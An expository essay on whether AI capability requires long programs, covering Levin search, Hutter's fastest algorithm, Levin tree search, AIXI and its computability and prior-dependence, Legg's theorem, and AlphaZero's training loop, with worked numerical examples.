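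The value of the tables also depends on the choice of c. *Tablebase suggestion* (Jouni and syzygy, 2026) discusses a test in which Stockfish, a leading chess engine, played 50,000 games without tables against a copy that had the six-piece tables. The version without tables was 1.26 Elo points weaker, with a margin of error of 1.46. So if c means winning whole games, 150 gigabytes of tables add almost nothing, because search makes up for their absence. The tables matter much more if c means always knowing the true result. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* gives a position in which Black has only one winning move. An engine with six-piece tables finds the move after a minute on a 16-thread laptop but rates Black as only slightly better, while the eight-piece table shows a forced win.

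Under a strict time limit, a program's length is again informative about how well it can play. A program that has time for only a few lookups can't work out the consequences of the rules, so it must already contain them, either as a table or as shortcuts that somebody found earlier. A pattern that takes five months to compute is no more useful to it than a random one. If no shortcuts exist, perfect play at that speed requires a long program. Nobody has proved that seven-piece chess lacks such shortcuts, so a short, fast and perfect program may exist.

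The length ceiling is based on Kolmogorov complexity, which doesn't limit how long a program can run. The non-increase law therefore doesn't apply to the length a program needs to answer within a second. In five months, for example, a closed system turned about a megabyte of code into 18.4 terabytes of chess endgame tables.

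## Levin search, a short program that solves any checkable problem

Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, doesn't require anyone to invent a method for the specific problem, such as retrograde analysis for endgame tables. It runs every possible program on the problem and stops when one prints a correct answer. The procedure fits in a few lines, yet it's as fast as the best program for the problem, apart from a constant factor that is usually astronomical.

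The procedure was almost not published. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), Levin recalls that Kolmogorov found the procedure's optimality too abstract and preferred another result in the same paper. Levin submitted the paper in a hurry because he was in trouble with the Communist authorities and expected to lose access to journals.

Levin search applies to problems whose answers are easy to check. Formally, there is a fast function g and a target x, and the task is to find a y with g(y) = x. In factoring, g multiplies numbers together and x is the number to factor. In mathematics, y can be a proof and g a proof checker that returns the theorem proved. The search goes like this:

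1. Write all programs in a binary code in which no program is the beginning of another.
2. Run them all in parallel, and give each program p a share 2^−l(p) of the computing time, where l(p) is its length in bits.
3. Whenever a program prints something, use g to check it.
4. Stop at the first answer that passes.

A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time, and an 11-bit program gets half of that. There are infinitely many programs, but their shares never add up to more than 1. The share of a program p, 2^−l(p), is the chance that a series of coin flips, written as bits, begins with p. The flips can't begin with two different programs, because no program is the beginning of another.

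(A real computer can't run infinitely many programs at once. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a version that works in phases with time budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. In a phase with budget T, it runs each program of up to log T bits for T · 2^−l(p) steps, starting from scratch. The restarts cost only a small constant factor.)

### The price of a long solution

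Suppose that p prints a correct answer, and that running p and checking its answer take t steps in total. Since p receives a share 2^−l(p) of all the steps, it will have had its t steps once the search as a whole has taken

2^l(p) · t

steps. Another program may succeed sooner, so this is an upper bound. It holds for every program that solves the problem, including programs that nobody has thought of.

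Take a machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second, about the speed of the largest supercomputers:

| Length of the solver | Steps to run and check it | Search time, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1,000 | 1.1 milliseconds |
| 40 bits | 1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 60 bits | 1,000 | 19 minutes |
| 100 bits | 1,000 | 40 million years |

Adding twenty bits to the length of the program that solves the problem increases Levin search's running time about as much as making that program run a million times longer. A 100-bit program is short, since twelve characters of ordinary text take 96 bits.

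The searcher is the same in every row, so its length can't be used to predict which of these problems it can solve. For a checkable problem that has a solution, length under a time limit, L(c, t), falls to the length of Levin search plus the checker once t is large enough. So without a time limit, the premise that greater capability requires greater complexity fails for every problem of this kind. The length of the solver does affect how long the search takes.

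A program that tries every possible answer in turn would be just as short and would also succeed eventually, but Levin search can find and use a faster method. *Universal Search* (2003), a blog post on computational complexity, uses factoring as its example. Nobody knows the fastest way to factor large numbers, but Levin search is slower than the fastest way only by a constant multiple, however large the number. The post adds that this constant is far too large for the method to be practical.

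### Levin complexity

Levin complexity combines the two costs of a program in one number:

Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log t : U, running p, prints x within t steps }

The logarithm is to base 2, and for a search problem t includes the steps spent checking the answer. Because 2^(l(p) + log t) equals 2^l(p) · t, Levin search takes about 2^Kt steps to find an answer. A thousand steps add about 10 bits, so the 40-bit solver in the table gives its answer a Kt of at most 50, and the 100-bit solver at most 110.

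Levin search therefore tries possible answers in order of increasing Kt rather than increasing length. Levin points out that a short proof may be harder to find than a long one. He also notes that Kt can measure the difficulty of a single problem, such as finding a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas complexity theory usually rates whole families of problems. Unlike K, Kt is computable and can rise in a closed system as the system spends more time computing.

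For the seven-piece endgame tables, the generator's 8 million bits account for almost all of the known upper bound on Kt. Its run takes roughly 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ steps, which adds only about 65 bits. De Man had already written the generator, so he had to wait only five months for it to run. A Levin search that had to find the same generator could take 2^8,000,000 times as long as running it.

Levin search trades one bit of program length against a doubling of the running time, but other exchange rates are possible. In *Frontier Search*, Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues describe a search that works with many of them. Someone who wants to compress a file as tightly as possible should care more about length, while someone who will run the program every day should care more about speed.

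### Hutter's fastest algorithm

In Levin search the factor 2^l(p) multiplies the running time for every input, however large. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced this factor to 5. His algorithm starts from a formal specification of the problem, which can be a slow program p* that computes the right answers. For an input x, it runs three processes side by side:

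- Process A gets 10% of the time. It goes through all proofs in a formal system of logic and looks for those which establish that some program p always gives the same answer as p*, and never takes longer than a stated bound t_p(x). It puts each such pair of program and bound on a list.
- Process B gets another 10%. It computes the bounds on the list for the actual input x, giving less time to longer entries as Levin search does, and keeps track of the program with the lowest bound.
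- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest bound so far for 1 step, then starts again with 2 steps, then 4, and so on, changing to a better program when B has found one. It stops when a program finishes.

For every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p.

The 5 comes from process C. Its repeated doubling can take up to four times t_p(x) steps, and it has only 80% of the machine. The exponential cost is in the other two terms:

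d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p) + l(t_p))

c_p = 40 · 2^(l(proof) + 1) · O(l(proof)²)

Here l(t_p) is the length of the program that computes the bound, and l(proof) is the length of the proof. The constant c_p doesn't grow with the input, so for large enough inputs it makes no difference, and Hutter notes that process A can save its progress for the next input. But a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, already makes c_p nearly 10³⁰³ steps, before the last factor. The machine from the table would need more than 10²⁷⁷ years. (Hutter's AIXItl, an agent with limits on computing time and program length, has a similar exponential cost.)

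Matrix multiplication illustrates the theorem. The textbook method takes about 2n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices, and Volker Strassen found one that takes about a constant times n^2.81 steps. Suppose there is a method that takes d · n² log n steps for some constant d, and that a proof of this exists. Hutter's algorithm would then take at most 5d · n² log n steps plus a constant, even though nobody has discovered the method.

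If the specification p* is the shortest program that provably solves the problem, the theorem's algorithm is only a constant longer than p*, and on large inputs its running time is within a factor of about 5 of that of any program with a proven and quickly computable time bound. Hutter concludes that a longer program can save at most a finite number of steps.

The endgame tables are consistent with this, even though their extra length saves five months. There are only finitely many seven-piece positions, so the inputs never become large enough for the constants to stop mattering, and a finite computation can still take longer than anyone could wait.

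Chedid claims to have removed the huge constants, leaving only a factor of order l(proof)². But his algorithm doesn't check a proof of l bits until its time budget reaches 2^l, and he derives the bound by assuming that it finishes by time t_p(x). The bound therefore covers only problems whose running time is already exponential in the length of the proof.

Hutter's algorithm ignores any program that lacks a proof, even one that always works. *Universal Search* gives the example of a good factoring heuristic that nobody can prove correct. Levin search would use it, because it only has to check the factors. The restriction to proofs also makes the theorem possible. Manuel Blum had shown that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless sequence of faster and longer ones.

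### What a search can check

Levin search checks wrong answers as well as right ones, so a slow check slows the whole search. Hutter again uses matrix multiplication as an example, since he assumes that checking a product takes about as long as computing it. Chess moves are also hard to check, since confirming that a move wins a seven-piece ending would require either the endgame tables or a very deep search.

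Some problems have no check of the required kind. If a set of logical conditions can't all be true at once, the search has no solution to find and runs forever. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, there may be no quick test of whether an action was the best. Hutter says his theorem doesn't help at all with problems that nobody has specified precisely.

An imperfect checker is also dangerous, because the search stops at the first output that passes. If a three-line program can exploit a mistake in the checker, the search will probably find that program long before it finds a real solution.

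Levin search needs only a problem and a checker. Both can be included in its code, which makes the search a closed system. A checker for factoring is short because it only has to multiply, but it can verify the right factors no matter how complicated the program that found them is.

### Shortening the solution with experience

If every extra bit doubles the search time, it's surprising that people can find long proofs. Levin observes that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet they proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He suspects that brains guess in an efficient, fairly universal way, and that the constant factors needn't be as bad as everyone assumes. Whether he is right is an open question. Formally, he asks whether some algorithm for a hard search problem is so good that no other can beat it tenfold, even on an infinite subset of cases.

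The length of a program depends on the language, and a language can include earlier solutions. According to Chedid, Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985 that a machine should write new programs as lists of references to old ones. Suppose the 100-bit solver in the table consists of two 40-bit routines and 20 bits that connect them. If the machine found both routines while solving easier problems and stored them in a library of 16, it can refer to each in 4 bits. The solver then takes 28 bits instead of 100. The search time drops from 40 million years to less than a millionth of a second, plus about two milliseconds for finding the routines. This works only if the routines the solver needs also solve easier problems.

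The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed two systems along these lines. Adaptive Levin search, which he published with Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering in 1997, gives each instruction an adjustable probability. After it solves a task, it raises the probabilities of the instructions in the successful program, so that similar programs get more time on the next task. His *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) stores successful programs and lets later ones call or copy them. It spends about half its time extending the most recent solver and half on new programs, so useless stored programs slow the search by only about a factor of two.

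Schmidhuber tested the solver on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Planning programs of the time tended to fail above 15 disks because they searched through sequences of moves. A short recursive program can solve the puzzle for any n. It calls itself to move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, then calls itself again to move the others on top of it. After practising on simpler tasks, the solver found a program that worked for up to 30 disks, where the shortest solution takes more than a billion moves.

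### Levin tree search

Levin tree search applies the same principle to sequences of moves instead of programs. Laurent Orseau, Levi Lelis and two colleagues introduced it in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018). The positions of a puzzle form a tree, with the starting position at the root and a branch for every possible move. A policy, usually a neural network, assigns a probability to each move. Multiplying the probabilities along the path to a position n gives π(n), which takes the place of 2^−l(p). If d(n) is the number of moves to that position, the search always continues from the position with the lowest

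d(n) / π(n).

Levin tree search reaches a solution n* after examining at most 1 + d(n*)/π(n*) positions. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) gives a short proof. Consider the ends of all the paths the search has followed by then. Each end n has a cost no higher than that of n*, so its path contains at most π(n) · d(n*)/π(n*) positions after the root. The probabilities of the ends add up to at most 1, so all the paths together contain at most d(n*)/π(n*) positions after the root, and the root adds one more.

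Suppose a puzzle takes 20 moves to solve, with four choices at each move. A policy that makes all choices equally likely gives the solution a probability of 4⁻²⁰, or 40 bits in Levin's terms, and the bound is about 22 trillion positions. If the policy gives each correct move a probability of 0.9, the solution takes 3 bits, and the bound is 165 positions.

The policy can learn this from the search itself, without being given any solutions. It starts with random settings, and the search runs on many puzzles with a small budget. Training then adjusts the policy to reduce the sum of d(n*)/π(n*) over the solved puzzles, and the search runs again on the remaining ones, with a larger budget if necessary.

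The 2023 paper replaced the neural network with a simpler policy from data compression, which combines the predictions of many small patterns. With this policy, the search solved random Rubik's Cubes after examining only a few hundred positions, while earlier learning programs had needed hundreds of thousands. On a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles, it solved every test case in a fraction of a second, while the neural network failed on most of them. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) takes its policy from a language model, using the model's probabilities for possible next steps in its reasoning, and the same kind of bound applies.

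Even a good policy can't help much if it gives no guidance for long stretches of the search. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) gives the example of a tree with two choices at each of 100 levels and a solution at one of its 2¹⁰⁰ ends. Halfway down are 1,000 positions marked as clues, and one of them leads to the solution. Levin tree search can't use the clues and may have to visit 2⁹⁹ positions, which would take 20,000 years at 10¹⁸ positions a second. A program that finds all the clues and starts a new search from each needs about 1,001 × 2⁵¹ visits, which would take a little over two seconds at the same speed.

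The new algorithm, root-LTS, in effect starts a search from every position it visits and divides the time among these searches according to a function called the rerooter. In the best case, with q evenly spaced clues on the way to the solution, a search that would take T steps takes on the order of q times the qth root of T. The search time depends on how many bits it takes to describe the hardest stretch between two clues, rather than the whole path. If there are too many misleading clues, the advantage disappears.

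The 2024 paper was purely theoretical. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, built rerooters and tested them on four kinds of puzzle. Their combined rerooter gives more time to positions that a neural network estimates to be near the goal, and to positions in parts of the puzzle that the search has hardly explored. The table gives the average number of positions each method examined per test problem:

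| Puzzle | Levin tree search | Combined rerooter | Best method without rerooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash (collect diamonds, unlock an exit) | 195,451 | 93 | 202 |
| CraftWorld (make tools from materials) | 306,224 | 1,348 | 1,413 |
| Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) | 1,914 | 1,736 | 1,201 |
| Travelling salesman on a grid | 217 | 56 | 46 |

Plain Levin tree search solved 10 of the 100 BoulderDash problems, while the combined rerooter solved all of them. Part of the difference comes from training. Methods that didn't finish training within a million seconds of computing time had learned little and did much worse in the tests.

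The best competing method in three of the four puzzles used explicit subgoals and came from *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025). It performed poorly on cluttered levels. When the researchers filled 30% of the BoulderDash levels with irrelevant dirt, one version of it solved 11 of 10,000 training problems before time ran out, while the combined rerooter solved all 10,000.

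Examining fewer positions doesn't always save time. On the travelling salesman problems, the combined rerooter examined about a quarter as many positions as plain Levin tree search but took 0.38 seconds per problem instead of 0.33. In Sokoban, it took 1.10 seconds instead of 0.76.

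## AIXI, a short definition of an optimal agent

Levin search works only on problems that come with a checker. A driver or an investor has no way to check that a decision was the right one, and instead acts, sees what happens, and acts again. In 2000 Marcus Hutter, who also devised the fastest algorithm described above, proposed a definition of the best possible agent for problems like these and called it AIXI. The agent starts out knowing only that some program could simulate its world.

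Hutter (2003) remarks in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play perfect chess but not to drive a car, because nobody has stated exactly what problem a driver has to solve. He offers AIXI as a general statement of such problems, and its definition fits on one line. This counts against the claim that greater capability always requires a longer description, since that claim would lead one to expect an optimal agent to have the longest description.

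### Solomonoff induction

AIXI makes its predictions by Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Hutter, in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a university course, explains it with coin flips. Feed a universal machine U an endless series of flips as its program. The chance that its output begins with the string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^−l(p),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. As in Levin search, 2^−l(p) is the chance that the flips begin with p. Once the data x have come in, the probability that y comes next is M(xy)/M(x). In effect, every program that has reproduced the data so far gets a vote on the next symbol, and each extra bit of length halves its vote.

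In his course, Hutter asks what follows 1, 2, 3, 4. The answer could be 5, by the rule n, or 29, by the rule n⁴ − 10n³ + 35n² − 49n + 24, which also fits the first four numbers. Solomonoff induction keeps both rules but gives nearly all the probability to 5, because the second rule takes many more bits to write down.

AIXI's predictions quickly approach the true probabilities. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) reproduce a proof that the expected squared errors of the predicted probabilities, added up over all time, come to at most K(μ) ln 2, where K(μ) is the complexity in bits of the true environment μ. If that complexity is 1,000 bits, the total is at most 693.

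### Choosing an action

AIXI deals with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. In cycle t it takes the action

aₜ* = arg max_{aₜ} Σ_{oₜrₜ} … max_{aₜ₊ₘ} Σ_{oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) · Σ_q 2^−l(q)

The equation is easiest to read from right to left:

- Each q is a program that could be the environment, and l(q) is its length. The last sum includes only those programs that, when U runs them on the agent's actions, print exactly the observations and rewards received so far, followed by the imagined future ones. A program that contradicts the past drops out.
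- The bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle to cycle t+m. The number m is the horizon, which says how far ahead the agent plans.
- Each Σ over o and r averages over what the environment might send back in that cycle.
- Each max assumes that the agent will then take the best action available, given what it will have seen by that time.
- "Arg max" stands for the action that gives the highest total, rather than the total itself.

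Suppose that AIXI faces a box with two buttons, and that only three programs fit everything it has seen:

| Environment | Length of program | Weight | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dud | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 coin | nothing |
| Jackpot | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 coin | 3 coins |
| Trap | 7 bits | 1/128 | 1 coin | nothing, and the box never pays again |

The weights are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1, so the probabilities are 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21. If only one press remains, the left button is worth 1 coin and the right button is worth 3 × 4/21, or about 0.57 coins, so AIXI presses left.

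With N presses remaining, it could try the right button first. If the box is a jackpot, it goes on pressing right and collects 3N coins. If nothing comes out, it goes back to the left button, which pays N − 1 coins in a dud and none in a trap. The average is

(4/21) · 3N + (16/21) · (N − 1) = (28N − 16)/21

coins, compared with N for always pressing left. From three presses upwards, trying the right button is better, and with ten presses it's worth 12.6 coins against 10. The equation has no separate term for curiosity. AIXI explores because each later max can make use of what an earlier press revealed.

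### The Legg-Hutter measure

The same weights can grade other agents. Shane Legg, then Hutter's doctoral student, worked with him on a formal measure of intelligence, which Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, discusses at length. It starts from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^−K(ν) · V(π, ν)

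Here π is a policy, a rule that picks an action for every history, and ν is an environment. V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of π in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In a world containing only the box, an agent that always presses left would score 10 before scaling, and AIXI would score 12.6.

AIXI has the highest possible score only because AIXI and the measure use the same weighted sum, so the value of this result depends on whether the weights are justified. Success in an environment of 20 bits counts for 1,024 times as much as success in one of 30 bits. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this justification.

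### A definition that no program can carry out

AIXI can be defined in a one-line equation, but K measures only the length of programs, and no program computes AIXI.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove by contradiction that no program can compute AIXI's actions. Suppose one did. Another program could then run it as a subroutine to simulate an environment that gives no reward while the agent takes the predicted actions, but full reward in every cycle after it first deviates. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it a positive weight w. As AIXI follows its own policy and receives no reward, its expected reward eventually falls below w. Deviating would then have an expected reward of at least w, so AIXI, which is optimal by definition, would have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

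Some uncomputable things are further out of reach than others. Imagine a halting oracle, a device that solves the halting problem. A second oracle could solve it for machines that have the first one, and so on upwards. Leike and Hutter work out how many levels of oracle are enough to compute AIXI's choices:

| Version of AIXI | The best action | An action within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Original definition, endless future | 3 | 2 |
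| Original definition, fixed lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| Revised definition, endless future | 2 | 1 |

Settling for an action within a small ε of the best saves one level, because the agent no longer has to determine whether two actions are exactly equal in value. A program that can only compute better and better approximations of two numbers may run forever without determining whether they differ.

Revising the definition removes another level. The original definition counts rewards only in futures that never end, while the revised one counts all rewards. Given a choice between one coin followed by the end of the world and a hundredth of a coin followed by an eternity without rewards, the original AIXI takes the hundredth of a coin and the revised AIXI takes the whole coin.

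An ordinary program can do the work of one level of oracle if it is allowed to change its answer. It prints a provisional action, revises it as it computes for longer, and eventually stops revising, but it cannot determine when its answer is final. So a short program with no time limit can approach a near-optimal AIXI.

(For any single fixed lifetime, a program for AIXI does exist, because a finite table can hold all its choices. With two actions, two possible responses and 100 cycles, the table needs one bit for every series of responses, or about 10³⁰ bits. No general method can fill it in.)

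### AIXItl

A counterexample to the length ceiling has to be a program, and Hutter constructed one. AIXItl is a computable agent with two limits, a time t and a length l. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, go through all proofs up to a chosen length, and look for programs that provably never overrate themselves. Such a program prints an action together with a rating, which is the reward it claims to be able to collect.
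2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run each remaining program for at most t steps.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating.

There are about 2^l programs of up to l bits, so each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. With a limit of 100 bits and 1,000 steps, AIXItl would take as long to choose each action as Levin search takes to find a 100-bit solver.

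Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any other agent within the same limits. The comparison covers only agents that provably never overestimate their expected reward, just as his fastest algorithm uses only provably correct programs.

The code for AIXItl is short. Informal estimates range from a page to about 300 lines, and 300 lines of 40 characters would be 96,000 bits. These are guesses, and nobody made them for a minimal machine. The numbers t and l add very little length. Setting l to a billion takes about 40 bits, and AIXItl is then at least as good as every agent of up to a billion bits that meets the conditions, though its own length is about a ten-thousandth of that. So if time doesn't matter, a program can be far more capable than its length would suggest.

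### Monte Carlo AIXI and later designs

Veness and colleagues built the first approximation of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run. They replaced both halves of the equation.

Planning with the full calculation requires following every possible future. The box has two buttons and three possible payments, so ten presses give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations. Monte Carlo AIXI instead simulates a random sample of futures, in which it tries more often the actions that have done well so far.

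For prediction, it replaces the set of all programs with a set of small decision trees, each of which predicts the next bit from the last few bits. Smaller trees get more weight. There are 458,330 such trees with up to five levels of branching and about 210 billion with up to six. Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, can average over all of them without listing them because they share most of their branches.

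The researchers gave the same agent several small games without telling it the rules. In one it looked for cheese in a maze, and in another it had to work out which of two doors hid a tiger. The others included noughts and crosses, a simplified poker, and rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. The agent came close to the best possible play in these games, in some cases only after hundreds of thousands of cycles. In a version of Pacman with a limited view, it learned to find food and avoid ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

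*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter account of the work, claims that the design largely preserves AIXI's generality. That seems generous, because a tree that looks only at the last few bits can't represent a program that counts to a thousand or computes the digits of π. When the data had no simple structure of the right kind, the agent did little better than learning by rote, and a faster computer wouldn't have enabled it to tell two faces apart in photographs. One compiled copy took up about three megabytes, or 24 million bits, nearly all of it mathematical libraries. As stored, this far weaker agent was therefore about 250 times as long as the estimate for AIXItl.

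More recent designs remove other parts of the equation. Self-AIXI, which *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) develops further, predicts its own later actions instead of searching exhaustively through the possible ones, and gradually improves its estimates of each action's value. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that predicts reward directly instead of modeling the environment. It predicts the total reward over a fixed number of future steps, rounded down to one of M levels. With 100 levels, the rounding error is below 0.01.

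Even with such designs, universal agents need a lot of computation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats existing approximations as a sign that the Legg-Hutter score can rise steadily with more computation and data, given the right algorithms. But it expects that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing computation for linear gains, and calls them more interesting in theory than in practice.

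### Legg's theorem

Legg's thesis, which predates Monte Carlo AIXI, calls the practical versions of universal AI "a mere shadow of their original founding theory". He asks whether people had simply not found the right conversion yet or whether something more fundamental stood in the way. His theorem of 2006, which came up in connection with Anton's argument, is the best support there is for linking length to capability:

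If a computable predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant. To prove it, take any predictor p and write a program that runs p on the bits printed so far, then prints the opposite of what p predicts. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong. Since the program is only a constant longer than p, the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) plus that constant. A predictor that learns everything up to n must therefore have a complexity of nearly n itself.

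*Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it eventually predicts every computable pattern correctly. Legg argues that no computable predictor meets this standard. He extends the conclusion to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards. He also proves that, for n above roughly 1,000, the usual formal systems can't prove that a given predictor learns all sequences up to n, even when it does. An AI that demanded such a proof before it replaced itself would never accept a successor of this kind.

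The theorem is compatible with AIXItl, which is short yet matches enormously long agents, because AIXItl has a time limit. It ignores any program that takes more than t steps per cycle, and a limit generous enough for every halting program of n bits would itself take about n bits to write down. Legg describes a predictor of about n + 2 log n bits that does learn every sequence of complexity up to n. Apart from some fixed code, those bits encode the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. The predictor uses this number to determine how many programs it has to wait for.

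The theorem is about the worst case. A predictor fails the test if there is even one sequence up to n that it can't learn, and the proof uses a sequence constructed to defeat that particular predictor. This can happen in practice. For example, an opponent who has a copy of your rock-paper-scissors program and a faster computer can beat it every time. But the weather doesn't depend on what a forecaster's program predicts. The failure also barely lowers the predictor's score on the Legg-Hutter measure, because an environment built from the sequence that defeats a 1,000-bit predictor has a weight of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

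Speed also limits how far the theorem applies to our world. Legg's short predictor, described earlier, can fail only on sequences that he calls practically impossible to compute. Unless some physical process computes such sequences, no one will observe them.

The short predictor is also too slow to be practical. Legg points out that his theorem still holds if the measure of complexity includes computing time as well as length, so a powerful predictor must be long or slow. This doesn't establish a length ceiling, because a powerful predictor could still be short if it were slow.

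### Choosing the universal machine badly

AIXI's weights depend on the universal machine U. Changing U alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant and adds at most a limited number of errors to Solomonoff induction, but no similar bound holds for an agent.

If a different machine had a one-bit program for the trap in the box example, the weights of dud, jackpot and trap would be in the ratio 16 : 4 : 64. Trying the right button first would be worth (28N − 16)/84 coins, less than a third of what the left button pays, so AIXI would never press right, even with a billion presses to go. It would never discover its mistake, because all three environments pay one coin for the left button. A difference of six bits in the length of one program would therefore change AIXI's behaviour permanently. An agent sees only the results of its own actions, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol whatever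 it predicted.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that this can happen with any computable policy. They give about half the total weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from it. They call this weighting a dogmatic prior. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so.

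The Legg-Hutter measure is subjective because it depends on the choice of universal machine. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on a measure built on another, and for some machines doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal if the set of environments is large enough, since it then includes environments that reward that policy and penalize all others.

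One reply is to make the agent explore more than AIXI does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random, in proportion to its current weights, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. In the box with the bad machine, the agent would pick the jackpot about once in 21 draws and press the right button. It would soon collect three coins a press if the box were a jackpot, but lose everything if the box were a trap. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe an exploring agent that is optimal in a weak long-run sense. An ordinary program can approach this agent if it may keep revising its answers. AIXI is not guaranteed to be optimal in this sense in every computable environment, although *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* repeats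 the older claim that AIXI eventually behaves optimally wherever the true environment has some weight.

Another reply is that the bad machines are unnatural. Leike and Hutter concede this for one of their examples, a machine that makes all actions look equally good, because that machine has no program shorter than the agent's whole lifetime. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter still accept AIXI as a possible gold standard for AI, though only relative to a choice of U.

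The choice of the universal machine U also affects any count of AIXI's length. Leike and Hutter prove that for an agent with a fixed lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one for some choice of U. The one-line equation therefore doesn't determine the agent's behaviour until U is specified, and a fair count has to include the bits needed to specify it. Specifying an ordinary programming language adds a modest number of bits, but a dogmatic machine can have an entire policy built into it.

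## AlphaZero and the source of its skill

AIXItl is short and, in theory, very capable, but it takes far too long to choose an action to be usable. AlphaZero is also short, and people have run it. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented it in December 2017 as one program that could teach itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). For each game, it started with the rules and a neural network with random weights, and it reached superhuman play within 24 hours.

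AlphaZero learned without seeing any human games, and its code stayed the same throughout. Anyone who accepted the length ceiling would expect very little from such a program. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) find it surprisingly hard to say where the information in AlphaZero's weights came from, because the usual measures of information imply that it learned almost nothing.

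### The training loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, had described AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, two months earlier. Both programs use a neural network f with adjustable weights θ. For a position s, the network computes

(p, v) = f_θ(s),

where p gives each move a probability and v forecasts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. With random weights, both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats four steps:

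1. Search. The program runs several hundred simulations from the current position (800 in AlphaZero, 1,600 in AlphaGo Zero). Each simulation follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the program hasn't looked at yet. The network evaluates that position once, and the value goes into a running average for every move on the way there.
2. Play. The program picks a move with a probability that depends on how many simulations went through it, then searches again from the new position. It plays both sides until the game ends.
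3. Score. The rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. Learn. For positions from recent games, the program adjusts the weights so that p moves towards the search's proportions, called π, and v moves towards z. The new weights play the next games.

Within a simulation, the program chooses the move a that has the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of simulations that have gone through it. The sum runs over all moves b in the position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. A move scores well if its average value is high, or if the network gave it a high probability and few simulations have gone through it.

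Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%, and c is 1. After 100 simulations, 90 have gone through A, with an average value of 0.1, and 10 through B, with an average of 0.3. A scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 10/91, or about 0.19, and B scores 0.3 + 0.2 × 10/11, or about 0.48, so the next simulation goes through B. If the averages stay where they are, about 108 of the first 800 simulations go through A and 692 go through B, which gives B about 86% of the simulations even though the network gave it a probability of only 20%.

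Training reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalizes a wrong forecast of the result. The last term keeps the weights small (its c is a different constant). The middle term is the length of a record of the search's choices, written in a code that fits the network's probabilities. In the example, with natural logarithms, it starts at 1.42 and would fall to 0.40 if the network learned to match the search exactly.

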